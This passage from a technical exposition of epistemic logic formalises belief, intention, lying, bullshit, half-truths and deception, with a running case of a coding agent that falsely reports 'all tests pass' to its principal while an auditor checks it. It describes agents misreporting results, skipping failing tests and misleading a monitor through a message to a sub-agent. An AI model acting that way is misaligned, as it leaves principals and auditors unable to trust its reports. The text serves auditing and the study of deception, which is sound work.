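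First-order logic can therefore describe belief once its domain includes worlds. The translation also shows why B_p creates an intensional context. Suppose the licence server is down at w1 and p knows it. Then σ and "the licence server is running" are both false at w1, but p believes only σ, because σ is true at w2 and the other sentence is false there. The predicates S and R_p are extensional, but replacing one sentence with the other inside B_p fails because B_p depends on worlds other than the actual one.

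Some first-order formulas cannot be translated back into belief formulas. Two models are bisimilar if their worlds can be matched so that matched worlds agree on the basic facts and every step along an agent's relation in one model has a matching step in the other. As *Propositional modal logic with implicit modal quantification* (2018) notes, modal formulas without quantifiers correspond to exactly the part of first-order logic that never distinguishes bisimilar models. For example, no belief formula is equivalent to R_a(w, w), "a leaves the actual world open". If we add an exact copy of w and, at both worlds, let a leave the copy open instead of w, R_a(w, w) becomes false, but every belief formula keeps its truth value.

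The translation does not specify what a world or the relation R_a corresponds to in an actual system. In the running case, we chose both to fit a story we had already told in English. The truth clause would not help b find out whether w2 is open to a. *Logical Foundations* counts this neutrality about an agent's inner workings as an advantage, whereas Lorini calls the semantics "ungrounded" because it does not explain where the open worlds come from.

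One existing definition of which worlds an agent leaves open applies to programs whose internal states we can list. A world is a state of the whole system, and an agent leaves open every world in which its own internal state is the same as in the world it is in. It therefore always leaves open the world it is in, so no agent can have a false belief, and p could not believe σ at w1.

### Common belief

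A group has a common belief in φ if everyone in it believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on without end. This holds at a world if φ is true at every world we can reach from it in one or more steps, where each step follows the relation of any member of the group.

From w1, the relations of a and p lead only to w1 and w2. B_p σ is true at both, so a and p have a common belief that p believes σ. They have no common belief that a believes σ, because B_a σ is false at w1. If we add b to the group, we also reach w3, where B_p σ is false, so the three agents have no common belief that p believes σ.

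No formula built from B_a and B_p alone expresses common belief. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for common knowledge, using pairs of long rows of worlds that differ only in one fact at the far end. A formula with fewer nested operators than the row has steps cannot distinguish the two rows, but common knowledge depends on that fact. Translating into first-order logic does not help, because first-order logic cannot define "reachable in some finite number of steps", for the same reason that it cannot define delegation chains. Logics of common belief therefore have to add a separate operator for it.

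### Names and the two scopes of "some"

If we put names inside B_a, we must specify what they refer to at each world. *On Quantified Modal Logic* (Fitting 1998) lets a name refer to different things in different worlds. Suppose deploy-bot and svc-114 are both account 1 in the actual world. Agent a considers only one world possible, in which deploy-bot is account 1, svc-114 is account 2, and only account 1 is compromised. Then a believes that deploy-bot is compromised and does not believe that svc-114 is, so this approach gives the right result on test 4.

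However, B_a Compromised(svc-114) is now ambiguous, because we could look up the name before or after moving to the open world. Fitting marks the difference by writing ⟨λx. φ⟩(c) for "the thing that c picks out here satisfies φ":

B_a ⟨λx. Compromised(x)⟩(svc-114)

⟨λx. B_a Compromised(x)⟩(svc-114)

In the first formula, which is *de dicto*, we move to the open world and then look up the name. There it picks out account 2, which is not compromised, so the formula is false. In the second, which is *de re*, we look up the name in the actual world, where it picks out account 1, and then move to the open world. Account 1 is compromised there, so the formula is true.

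A name may also pick out something in the worlds open to a but nothing in the actual world, as when a has invented the account admin-7. Agent a can then believe that admin-7 is compromised even though the account does not exist. This avoids the difficulty that Loar's form had with invented accounts.

The operator does less well than Quine's notation when a believes of one account, under different names, both that it is compromised and that it is clean. The variable x stands for the same account in every world, so account 1 would have to be both compromised and clean in every open world, which axiom D rules out. To allow both beliefs, we would have to let variables range over ways of picking out an account, somewhat like McCarthy's concepts.

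For test 5, suppose a leaves forty worlds open and a different account is compromised in each. Of these two formulas, the first is true and the second is false:

B_a ∃x Compromised(x)

∃x B_a Compromised(x)

Exportation is invalid even if a knows that the accounts have numbers. Let k again be "the compromised account with the lowest number". In each open world, k refers to the compromised account, so B_a Compromised(k) is true. But k refers to a different account in each world, and no account is compromised in all forty, so ∃x B_a Compromised(x) is false. We therefore do not need a special rule to block exportation. It becomes valid with the extra premise ∃x B_a(k = x), that there is an account which a believes to be k.

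Moore's definition of ability, which *Logical Foundations* describes, uses the same distinction. An agent can open a safe if there is some action that it knows will open the safe. It isn't enough to know that some combination or other would work. Likewise, a can shut the intruder out if there is a lock command that it knows will do so. (It could, of course, lock all forty accounts.)

According to *Modal Logics Between Propositional and First Order*, even without quantifiers, if a language has flexible names and can express equality, no program can decide validity for any of the logics from K4 to S5, including KD45.

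### Quantifying over believers

In B_a, "a" is a fixed label on the operator, so a quantifier cannot bind it. If there are only three agents, we can write "some agent believes σ is false" as B_a ¬σ ∨ B_b ¬σ ∨ B_p ¬σ. That does not work if a can create sub-agents, because we may not know how many there will be.

Melvin Fitting, Lars Thalmann and Andrei Voronkov introduced term-modal logic in 2001 to remove this limitation. The label can be any term, including a variable, so we can write "someone told p what is in r while believing σ false" as

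∃x (Tells(x, p, r) ∧ B_x ¬σ)

We can also describe what all the members of a group believe. A review of *The monodic fragment of propositional term modal logic* (2019) gives the example "every Christian believes in the existence of God", which has the form ∀x (Christian(x) → B_x ∃y God(y)). The first-order translation uses one three-place relation among a world, an agent and another world, instead of a separate two-place relation R_a for each agent.

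*Two variable fragment of Term Modal Logic* (Padmanabha and Ramanujam, 2019) uses models in which each world has its own set of agents. Any agent that exists at a world must also exist at every world accessible from it. So p can believe in a sub-agent that does not exist, but cannot doubt the existence of one that does. An audit needs to express such doubt, since principals often don't know which sub-agents are running. We can express it by letting every possible agent exist at every world and adding a predicate for "is running".

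For several agents with fixed labels and no quantifiers, a program can decide whether any formula is valid in the standard logics of knowledge. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reports that this problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known method can take exponential time. Term-modal logic, however, is undecidable because it contains first-order logic. It remains undecidable even if we remove all the predicates and keep only sentence letters, because nested beliefs can replace the predicates. Instead of P(x, y), we can write that x leaves open a world at which y leaves open a world where some sentence letter is true.

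Several restrictions make it decidable again:

- We can limit formulas to two variables, with no names and no equality, as Padmanabha and Ramanujam prove. "There is someone whom everyone believes to have lied", ∃y ∀x B_x Lied(y), is still allowed.
- If we use only sentence letters, we can require that the formula after B_x has no free variable except x. This rules out ∃y ∀x B_x B_y σ, "there is someone whom everyone believes to believe σ".
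- We can fix a finite number of agents and objects, as in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019).

The last restriction suits an audit of a finished session, where the list of agents is complete. Padmanabha and Ramanujam do not impose the KD45 conditions on their relations, so their result does not automatically extend to KD45.

### Believing too much

The operator fails test 6. The sentences σ and "σ, and either the licence server is running or it is not" are true at the same worlds, so agent a cannot believe one without believing the other. Hintikka recognised the general problem, known as logical omniscience, in 1962. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) distinguishes several forms of it, including closure under implication, closure under equivalence, and a rule that agents know every valid sentence.

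Closure under implication is the most serious problem for an accusation of lying. Suppose the test log shows 3,998 tests run and 3,981 passed. Agent a reads both numbers, doesn't compare them, and writes "all tests pass". In every world where both numbers are correct, 17 tests did not pass. So σ is false at every world open to a, which in this model means that a believes σ is false, and a's careless error counts as a lie.

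It can also make a victim impossible to describe. If p believes both numbers and the report, no world fits all of p's beliefs, and axiom D does not allow that. The same problem arises for claims about what code does. Suppose agent a falsely reports that a sorting function works on every input. If arithmetic and the programming language work the same way in every world, the report is false in every world that contains this code. Anyone who knows what the code is therefore cannot believe the report, so a cannot deceive them about it.

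If B_a φ means "φ follows from what a believes", it describes what a could have worked out. To show that a lied, b needs a narrower claim about what a actually believed.

**Awareness.** Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern keep B_a for this broad sense, which they call implicit belief, and add a list of the sentences that a is aware of at each world. An agent explicitly believes φ when it implicitly believes φ and φ is on its list. If the sentence about the licence server is missing from a's list, a can explicitly believe σ without explicitly believing the longer sentence, so this approach passes test 6. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) adapts the approach to knowledge and blocks closure under implication in the same way. Axiom 5 also fails for its explicit knowledge.

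Whether this clears the careless agent of lying depends on what awareness means. Agent a wrote σ, so it presumably has both σ and its negation in mind. If awareness means having a sentence in mind, a explicitly believes ¬σ and is still a liar. Agent a is not a liar only if awareness means something like having worked out whether the sentence is true. Fagin and Halpern allow several interpretations, including being able to compute the answer within some limit of time or memory. Lorini objects to this ambiguity.

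Another problem, under any choice of meaning, is that awareness can only remove beliefs. Since a does not implicitly believe σ, no list can make a explicitly believe it, even though a sincere but careless agent does believe σ.

**Impossible worlds.** We can instead add worlds that do not obey logic. In an impossible world, the test log can contain both numbers while all the tests pass, or σ can be true while "σ, and either the licence server is running or it is not" is false. Hintikka defended this approach in 1975. The worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs can include impossible ones, but we still test validity only at possible worlds, so logic itself does not change.

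Impossible worlds handle both the careless agent and the deceived principal. But if we allow every impossible world, we can give an agent any set of beliefs by having it consider only one world possible, where exactly those sentences are true. The worlds then give us no more information than a list of the sentences the agent believes. We could allow only some impossible worlds, such as those without obvious contradictions, but then we need a theory of what is obvious to a given agent.

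**Belief bases.** Lorini starts from a list of each agent's beliefs and uses it to determine which worlds are possible for that agent. A world consists of some basic facts and, for each agent, a belief base, which is a set of stored formulas. Agent a explicitly believes φ if φ is in a's base. A world is open to a if every formula in a's base is true there. Agent a implicitly believes whatever is true at every world open to a. We consider only worlds that fit the agents' common ground, which is what they all take for granted.

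For example, let τ (tau) be "the test run ended with exit code 1", and let the common ground include τ → ¬σ. Suppose a's base contains τ and "p explicitly believes σ". Then τ is true and σ is false at every world open to a, so a believes ¬σ implicitly, but not explicitly, because ¬σ is not in its base. Also, p's base contains σ at every world open to a, so a implicitly believes that p implicitly believes σ. We did not have to choose R_a by hand. A program can also decide whether any given formula is satisfiable.

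This helps b distinguish an accusation of lying from one of negligence, since lying requires an explicit belief and negligence may require only an implicit one. But b still has to find a's belief base. If a is a coding agent, its context window or notes file is an obvious candidate, though a may have rejected a claim it read there or written a note it did not believe.

Implicit belief is still closed under logical consequence, so an agent with a contradictory base implicitly believes everything. Suppose a's base contains four formulas: the last line of output is "OK"; if the last line is "OK", then σ; the exit code was 1; and if the exit code was 1, then ¬σ. No world fits all four. *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments* (Lorini 2025) adds a *focused* implicit belief, which covers only what follows from a chosen part of the base. A part of the base is an argument for a conclusion if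 it is consistent, the conclusion follows from it, and the conclusion would not follow if any formula were removed. Agent a then has one argument for σ and another for ¬σ, and b needs to find out which one a drew on when it wrote r.

Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each stored formula a weight, and add up the weights when a group pools its bases. The strength of a conclusion is the largest weight we can remove from the pooled base, no matter which formulas we take it from, without losing the conclusion. If b stores "test t failed" with weight 2 and a second reviewer stores it with weight 1, together they believe ¬σ with strength 2. If a has misread the log and stores σ with weight 1, the three disagree with strength 1, because removing σ would restore consistency.

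Agents may also reason incompletely or badly. Gutsche (2026), in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, replaces logical consequence with a separate function for each agent that takes a set of formulas and returns everything the agent can infer from it. In one example, Alice finds a restaurant cheap. She believes that Bob agrees with her whenever she finds a place cheap, and that whatever Bob calls cheap is expensive by her standards. She never combines the two rules, so she neither notices the contradiction nor ends up believing everything. Gutsche also shows that ordinary possible-worlds models fit exactly those agents whose reasoning is logically complete.

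Konolige's agents may miss consequences but always make sound inferences, whereas Gutsche's agents can make unsound ones. For example, if the agent that reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output had inferred "no errors" from "236 files processed", its report was sincere but its reasoning was faulty.

Gutsche requires that an agent with more information can infer at least as much as before. Language models can break this rule by spotting a failed test in a ten-line log and missing it in a log of ten thousand lines. Gutsche notes that arbitrary functions could replace the ones that obey this rule. But an arbitrary function puts no limits on what an agent may infer, so b would have to establish each of a's conclusions separately.

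## Defining lying and deceiving with belief, intention and communication

With belief operators we can write that a believed the tests had failed, B_a ¬σ, and that p believed they had passed, B_p σ. Neither formula mentions the report or what a was trying to achieve by sending it, and b's accusation depends on both. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define lying and several related acts with three operators:

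- B_a φ: a believes φ.
- I_a φ: a intends φ.
- C_ab φ: a communicates φ to b.

The belief, intention and communication operators have truth clauses of the same form. I_a φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world that fits a's intentions there, and C_ab φ is true when φ is true at every world that fits what a has communicated to b. Unlike "says" in the access-control calculus, C_ab specifies the addressee. It covers any way of informing someone, with or without words.

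| Axioms for | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Belief | KD45 |
| Intention | I_a(φ → ψ) → (I_a φ → I_a ψ); I_a φ → ¬I_a ¬φ |
| Communication | C_ab(φ → ψ) → (C_ab φ → C_ab ψ); C_ab φ → ¬C_ab ¬φ |
| Beliefs about one's intentions | I_a φ → B_a I_a φ; ¬I_a φ → B_a ¬I_a φ |
| Beliefs about one's messages | C_ab φ → B_a C_ab φ; ¬C_ab φ → B_a ¬C_ab φ |
| Intentions about one's messages | C_ab φ → I_a C_ab φ; ¬C_ab φ → I_a ¬C_ab φ |

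There is also a rule that if φ is valid, so are B_a φ, I_a φ and C_ab φ.

Like "says", C_ab is closed under logical consequence. An agent also communicates every logical truth to everyone, even when it sends nothing, and it cannot send contradictory messages. If we count arithmetic as part of the logic, no agent can send a report that states that 3,981 of 3,998 tests passed and then concludes "all tests pass".

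The last formula in the table is the hardest to accept because it implies that agent a intends every omission it makes. Even if a never thought of telling p about the licence server, its silence counts as deliberate. Agent b would do better to drop this axiom, and none of the results below depends on it.

### Foreseen side effects

Because I_a is an operator of the same kind as B_a, an agent intends every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it intends. If agent a intends that the build succeeds, it also intends that either the build succeeds or the repository vanishes. An auditor searching for intentions that mention the repository vanishing would therefore find one in every agent that intends the build to succeed.

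An agent a need not intend what it merely believes will follow from something it intends. Let φ be "r goes out tonight" and ψ be "p wakes up". Consider two worlds, w4 and w5, where r goes out in both but p wakes up only in w4. Suppose that at w4, only w4 is compatible with a's beliefs, while both worlds are compatible with a's intentions. Then B_a(φ → ψ) and I_a φ are true at w4, but I_a ψ is false, because p does not wake up in w5. This is the counterexample we need for test 7.

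An older theory ties intention more closely to belief. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) wanted to specify when an agent can drop a goal. According to the lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, each agent in their theory has a belief relation and a goal relation, and every world that fits its goals must also fit its beliefs. So whatever an agent believes, it also has as a goal, which the slides describe as accepting the inevitable.

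Plain goals therefore fail test 7. If a believes φ → ψ, it has φ → ψ as a goal. Goals are closed under logical consequence, so if a also has the goal φ, it has the goal ψ. The slides call this the dentist problem. Someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt does not intend the pain.

Cohen and Levesque's answer is to define intention through *persistent* goals. An agent has φ as a persistent goal when two conditions hold:

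- It has the goal that φ come true later, and believes that φ is not true now.
- It does not drop this goal before it believes either that φ has come true or that φ never will.

Suppose p is asleep, and a has the persistent goal of sending r and believes the notification will wake p. At 23:30, a learns that p's phone is on silent. It drops the goal that p wake up, although it believes neither that p has woken nor that p never will. So waking p was not a persistent goal, and the inference in test 7 is invalid.

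That counterexample depends on a changing its mind. Suppose instead that a learns nothing new and sends r at 23:40, still believing that the notification will wake p. Then a keeps the goal of p's waking until it believes that p is awake. Both conditions hold, so a had a persistent goal of waking p. The definition depends only on what a actually went on to do, so when nothing unexpected happens, it can fail to distinguish a foreseen effect from an intended one. The same would be true of an agent that wrote "all tests pass" only to fill in a status line, and foresaw that p would believe it.

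Sakama and colleagues avoid this result because their intention relation is independent of the belief relation. But this also means that very little connects I_a to anything else about the agent. In their logic, a can intend something that it believes to be false and impossible to change, and it need not act on its intentions or stick to them. To find out whether I_a B_p σ is true, b needs evidence from outside the logic, such as what a would have written if nobody were going to read it.

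### Lies

LIE_ab(σ), "a lies to b about σ", is short for

C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

This definition of lying follows one of the two that the philosopher James Mahon judged best in a survey of twelve definitions. It has four conditions: the liar makes a statement, makes it to an addressee, believes it to be false, and intends the addressee to believe it to be true. The formula C_ab σ covers the first two conditions.

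The addressee condition has awkward results when agents know that someone is monitoring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who believe that the FBI is tapping their phone. One tells the other a false time for a pick-up to mislead the FBI. The speaker is not lying to the FBI, because the speaker is not addressing it. Similarly, a might send σ to a sub-agent, c, knowing that b reads all their messages and hoping to mislead b. Then I_a B_b σ is true and C_ab σ is false, so a has not lied to b. If b's job is to monitor agents, its rules should cover this case separately.

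The encyclopedia also holds that nobody can lie to something they believe is not a person, and gives robots as an example. If so, agent a could not lie to a principal it believed to be another AI system. Sakama and colleagues do not set this limit, because they count robots and computer programs as agents.

A liar may be aiming at a belief about itself. In Mahon's example, a crime boss secretly believes that one of his henchmen is a police informant, and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss can't intend the henchman to believe this, because the henchman knows better. He intends the henchman to believe that the boss believes it:

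C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ

A coding agent could do the same. Suppose a knows that p has already seen the failing log, but still writes "all tests pass" in the hope that p will think a misread the log and was careless rather than dishonest. This is not a lie under the first definition, but it is under Mahon's second, which accepts either intention.

Some speakers do not care whether anyone believes their actual words. Sakama and colleagues mention a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. All she wants the caller to believe is that she can't talk now. They call this a lie with an objective. If a's objective was for p to believe φ, "the ticket can close", the formula is

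I_a B_p φ ∧ ¬B_a B_p φ ∧ B_a B_p(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ap σ

Under this definition, a intends p to believe φ, does not think p believes it yet, thinks p accepts that φ is true if σ is, and communicates σ while believing it false. Despite the name, this need not be a lie under the first definition, because a may not intend p to believe σ itself. If the evidence is only that a wanted the ticket closed, b may be able to show no more than this.

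### Bullshit, withholding and half-truths

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say when they are indifferent to whether it is true. Sakama and colleagues define it as

C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ

The formula is true of a if a never ran the tests, had no view about whether they pass, and wrote "all tests pass" because reports usually end that way. Their example is a financial consultant who charges by the hour and recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good buy. The consultant doesn't care what the client believes about the shares, but a salesperson on commission does. To cover such cases, their definition of intentional bullshit adds I_a B_b σ to the formula.

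The formula requires only a lack of belief, which is broader than indifference. It also covers an agent that spends an hour looking for the cause of a bug, remains undecided, and then reports one candidate as fact. The operator does not allow for degrees of belief, so an agent that is fairly sure of σ but does not quite believe it is bullshitting if it reports σ. It should report that σ is likely instead.

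Two statements that are each bullshit can together amount to a lie. Suppose a knows that one of two test suites failed but not which one. It tells p that the first suite passed and that the second suite passed, and intends p to believe both. Each statement is bullshit, but a has also communicated that both suites passed, which it believes to be false.

To withhold σ is to believe it, not communicate it, and intend that the other agent not believe it:

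¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

In the running case, a withholds ¬σ. Any agent that lies about σ also withholds ¬σ. It believes ¬σ, and because it has communicated σ, it has not communicated ¬σ. It also intends p not to believe ¬σ, because it intends p to believe σ and no agent in this logic believes both.

The same formula is true of an agent that keeps a password from a stranger, which is hardly dishonest. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that withholding information is wrong only when something like a promise or a professional duty requires the agent to share it, and that their logic cannot express duties. Bridewell and Isaac argue in *Reasoning About Deceit* that an agent reasoning about deceit must represent norms of behaviour as well as other agents' minds.

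A half-truth is a sincere statement that the speaker expects to mislead. Let ν (nu) be "the tests for the new module pass", and suppose that a believes ν. For a to tell p the half-truth ν in order to make p believe σ, all of these must hold:

- C_ap ν ∧ B_a ν ∧ I_a B_p ν: a sincerely tells p that ν, and intends p to believe it.
- ¬B_a B_p σ: a does not think that p already believes σ.
- B_a B_p(ν → σ): a thinks p believes that if the new module's tests pass, they all do.
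- B_a ¬σ ∧ ¬C_ap ¬σ: a believes that σ is false and does not tell p so.
- I_a B_p σ: a intends p to believe σ.

Sakama and colleagues rank half-truths as the mildest form of dishonesty, and advise agents never to lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth will achieve the same objective. Their reasons are that a half-truth is less immoral and that an agent caught telling one is punished more lightly. A principal has less reason to accept this ranking, because a successful half-truth leaves p just as wrong about the tests as a successful lie would, and b will find no false sentence in the message log.

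### Three cases and no fourth

When an agent communicates something and intends the hearer to believe it, the communication is either sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. To prove this, suppose that C_ap σ and I_a B_p σ are true.

1. Either a believes σ or it does not. If it does, the communication is sincere.
2. If a does not believe σ, either it believes ¬σ or it does not. If it does, all three conditions for a lie hold.
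3. If it believes neither σ nor ¬σ, the communication is intentional bullshit.

The proof uses only the fact that agent a either has a given belief or lacks it, so the result would hold for any belief operator. With axiom D, the cases also do not overlap. Without D, an agent could believe both σ and ¬σ, and its report would then be both sincere and a lie.

If b shows that a intended p to believe σ but did not believe σ itself, then a's report is either a lie or bullshit. Either is a good reason to reject the report, so b does not need to determine which it is.

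The result does not cover messages sent without the intention to deceive, such as the crime boss's statement or a status line that a fills in without caring who reads it. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers now deny that lying requires this intention, so they would call more of these cases lies. If p and a both know that the tests failed, and a solemnly writes "all tests pass" for the record, these philosophers could say that a has lied although it expects to fool nobody.

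### Does a liar believe that it is lying?

In this logic it always does. The proof takes the three parts of the definition in turn.

1. C_ap σ → B_a C_ap σ, by the axiom for beliefs about messages.
2. B_a ¬σ → B_a B_a ¬σ, by axiom 4.
3. I_a B_p σ → B_a I_a B_p σ, by the axiom for beliefs about intentions.
4. LIE_ap(σ) → B_a(C_ap σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_p σ), from 1, 2 and 3, since an agent that believes three things believes their conjunction.

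The formula in the brackets in line 4 is LIE_ap(σ), so LIE_ap(σ) → B_a LIE_ap(σ).

If a is not lying, at least one of the three parts is false, and by the axioms with negations, a believes that part is false. So a believes that it is not lying. An agent in this logic can never be wrong about whether it is lying, and if it falsely denies having lied, the denial cannot be an honest mistake.

For an AI agent, line 1 is fairly safe to assume, because an agent's own messages are usually in its context. Line 3 is much more doubtful. Suppose training rewarded a whenever a reviewer accepted its report, and a now words every report in whatever way will get it accepted. We might have good grounds to say that a intends p to believe its reports, but it would not follow that a has any belief about this intention. If b asked, a might sincerely answer that it was only summarising its work.

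The axioms also imply that no agent can bullshit about its own beliefs. Suppose a does not believe that it believes σ. Then by axiom 4 it does not believe σ, and by axiom 5 it believes that it does not. So a always has a view about whether it believes σ. If a tells p, "I believe this fix works," the statement must match that view or contradict it. But a language model might produce this sentence only because such reports often contain it.

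We can give up these axioms and keep every definition. The proof that there are only three cases still holds because it does not use the axioms. Agent b loses only the assumption that a liar could have told b that it was lying.

### Adding success

Since deceiving must succeed, Sakama and colleagues add a causal connective. They read φ ⇒ ψ as "ψ is a consequence of φ", and it implies that φ and ψ are both true. Deception by lying is then

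LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ

The other acts have similar formulas. With intentional bullshit, the consequence is again B_b σ. With a half-truth, it is B_b δ, where δ is the false conclusion the speaker had in mind. Withholding σ is deception if the consequence is B_b ¬σ. However, an agent that withholds σ need only intend the hearer not to believe σ, so a resulting belief in ¬σ may be more than the agent intended.

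We can't replace ⇒ with "and". Suppose a broken dashboard has already convinced p that the tests passed, and p never opens r. Then a has lied and p believes σ, but the lie didn't cause the belief.

Whether ⇒ itself excludes this case depends on its exact semantics, which Sakama and colleagues leave to other work. They explain that φ ⇒ ψ is true when ψ holds at all the φ-worlds selected relative to the actual world. A common choice is to select the φ-worlds most like the actual one. But if a did lie, the most similar world in which a lies is the actual world itself. The formula would then be true whenever a lies and p believes σ, whether or not the lie caused the belief.

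We could add the condition that p would not have believed σ if a had not lied. This handles the dashboard case, but if two agents lie to p and either lie would have been enough, neither counts as deceiving p. The condition also excludes an agent whose lie only reinforces a belief that p would have kept anyway, although Sakama and colleagues want to allow for deception that helps a hearer keep a belief.

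### The missing falsity condition

The formula does not require σ to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery. By chance the man is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied and the guards believed him, but he did not deceive them about where his comrade was.

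The same thing happens in the case where agent a read yesterday's log by mistake and its lie turned out to be true. Two worlds are enough to model this case, the actual world w6 and the world as a believes it to be, w7.

| World | σ | Fits a's beliefs | Fits a's intentions | Fits a's message to p | Fits p's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w6 | true | w7 | w6 | w6 | w6 |
| w7 | false | w7 | w6 | w6 | w6 |

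At w6, C_ap σ is true because w6 is the only world that fits the message, and σ is true there. B_a ¬σ is true because σ is false at w7. I_a B_p σ is true because p believes σ at w6. So a is lying. If p believes σ because of the lie, then LIE_ap(σ) ⇒ B_p σ is true, and a has "deceived" p into a true belief. This fails Test 2, which requires σ to be false whenever a has deceived p about it.

The repair is to add the missing condition:

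(LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ) ∧ ¬σ

We put ¬σ outside the causal part because the lie did not cause the tests to fail. B_b σ and ¬σ now both follow, so test 2 succeeds. The other forms of deception need a similar addition.

With this repair, even an agent with perfect introspection can be wrong about whether it has deceived someone. At w6, a believes that it has given p a false belief about the tests, but it has not.

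The crime boss's kind of lie does not need the extra condition. There the liar a wants the hearer to believe B_a σ, which is false by axiom D because a believes ¬σ. So if a misread the log but also intended p to think it sincere, and p did, then a deceived p about a's own belief, not about the tests. That should matter to p when deciding whether to keep using a.

The repaired notation also passes tests 3 and 7. It fails test 6, now for intending and communicating as well as believing. The language has no names or quantifiers, so we cannot state tests 4 and 5 in it. For test 1, we have to either write "someone deceived someone" as a long disjunction over all pairs of agents or add the variable labels of term-modal logic.

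### Definitions without a lie

Barry O'Neill proposed a simpler definition of deception in 2003:

I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ B_b σ

This definition of deception does not require a to do anything. If p believes the broken dashboard, and a is content to leave it broken and intends p to keep believing σ, then a has deceived p. The definition also does not require σ to be false.

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) simulates an agent called Donald that wants another agent, Ivan, to reach a conclusion Donald believes to be false. In one run, Donald estimates its chance of success at 0.26. As a cautious deceiver it wants at least 0.75, so it decides to answer truthfully. But Ivan is sceptical, assumes the answer is a lie, and reaches the conclusion Donald had wanted. If Donald's desire counts as an intention, O'Neill's formula is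 true even though Donald only told the truth.

Babak Firozabadi and colleagues (1998) do require agency. Their operator E_a means "a brings it about that", and one of their definitions is

B_a ¬σ ∧ E_a B_b σ

A second version replaces B_a ¬σ with ¬B_a σ. Neither version requires communication, so both cover deception without a message. For example, a might mark a failing test to be skipped, so that p runs the suite, sees no failures and concludes that all the tests pass. However, the formulas do not require intention either. If a knows that the tests failed and accidentally leaves the dashboard showing green, it still brings about p's false belief.

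In the logic of *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021), agent a deceives agent p about φ if a knows that its own choice ensures that p will believe φ, and a believes that φ will be false. To ensure p's belief, the choice must lead to it no matter what the other agents do, and the belief must not have been inevitable.

This definition is too strict in one respect. If p could have opened the log at the moment when it trusted r instead, a's choice did not ensure that p would believe σ, so by this definition a did not deceive p. The definition is also too lenient, because it requires an agent to know the effect but not to intend it. An agent that writes a false status line only to close a ticket, knowing that p is bound to believe it, counts as a deceiver, so the side-effect problem returns. Bonnet and colleagues also leave out the requirement that φ be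 false, as do Sarkadi and colleagues in their definition of successful deception.

### How the definitions score

In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) drew up lists of conditions from the philosophical literature and checked several formal definitions against them. A definition of lying must include the same four conditions as LIE_ab(σ) and must not require the lie to succeed.

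Only one definition of lying, from a 2010 paper by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, met all these conditions. It is the same as LIE_ab(σ). A 2009 definition by Caminada alone includes neither an addressee nor an intention. O'Neill's fails because the intention it requires is for the hearer to believe that the speaker is sincere. The crime boss has this intention, so O'Neill's definition would have scored better if Heidenreich had used Mahon's second definition as the standard.

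Heidenreich's account of deceiving replaces the statement with evidence of any kind and requires the deception to succeed. The review covers definitions by O'Neill, by Firozabadi and colleagues, by Georg Meggle, and by Andrew Jones and Firozabadi, as well as the 2010 paper's own definition of deception and eight by Sakama and Caminada. None of these definitions meets every condition.

| Definition of deceiving | Faults that Heidenreich finds |
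|---|---|
| Firozabadi and colleagues (1998) | no intention, no evidence; two of four versions do not require success |
| Meggle (2000) | requires a statement |
| Jones and Firozabadi (2001) | no intention |
| O'Neill (2003) | no evidence |
| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010) | does not require success; requires a statement that the speaker believes |
| Sakama and Caminada (2010) | no evidence |

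Heidenreich's list for deceiving requires the deceiver to believe that σ is false and the hearer to believe σ, but it does not require σ to be false. A definition could therefore meet every condition on the list and still fail test 2. Ibbieta would count as having deceived the guards, since he gave them evidence, intended them to believe it, and succeeded.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive. Heidenreich requires one because most philosophers do, but notes that Jonathan Adler does not, and considers its absence from Jones and Firozabadi's definition a minor fault. Joseph Ellin agrees with Adler, and *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes him as holding that deception "can be inadvertent". Sakama and Caminada give two versions of each of their eight definitions, one that requires intention and one that does not.

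For an audit it is more useful to keep the cases apart than to decide which of them deserve the word. Using Firozabadi's operator, we can distinguish three:

| Case | Formula |
|---|---|
| a misled p. | E_a B_p σ ∧ ¬σ |
| a knowingly misled p. | E_a B_p σ ∧ ¬σ ∧ B_a ¬σ |
| a intentionally misled p. | E_a B_p σ ∧ ¬σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_p σ |

Each formula implies the one above it. An honest mistake can satisfy the first formula, and the agent that only wanted to close its ticket satisfies the second if it knew that σ was false. People who disagree about whether that agent deceived p can still agree about which formulas are true of it. Checking the first formula requires no evidence about a's beliefs or intentions, so b can count the cases that satisfy it from the test logs and p's later actions.

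## Calculating how a false report changes beliefs

To deceive p, a has to cause p's false belief, but a possible-worlds model records only who believes what at one moment. Dynamic epistemic logic adds change over time by treating a message as an operation that turns one model into another. We can then use what p believed before reading r to calculate what p believes afterward.

### A true report and a lie

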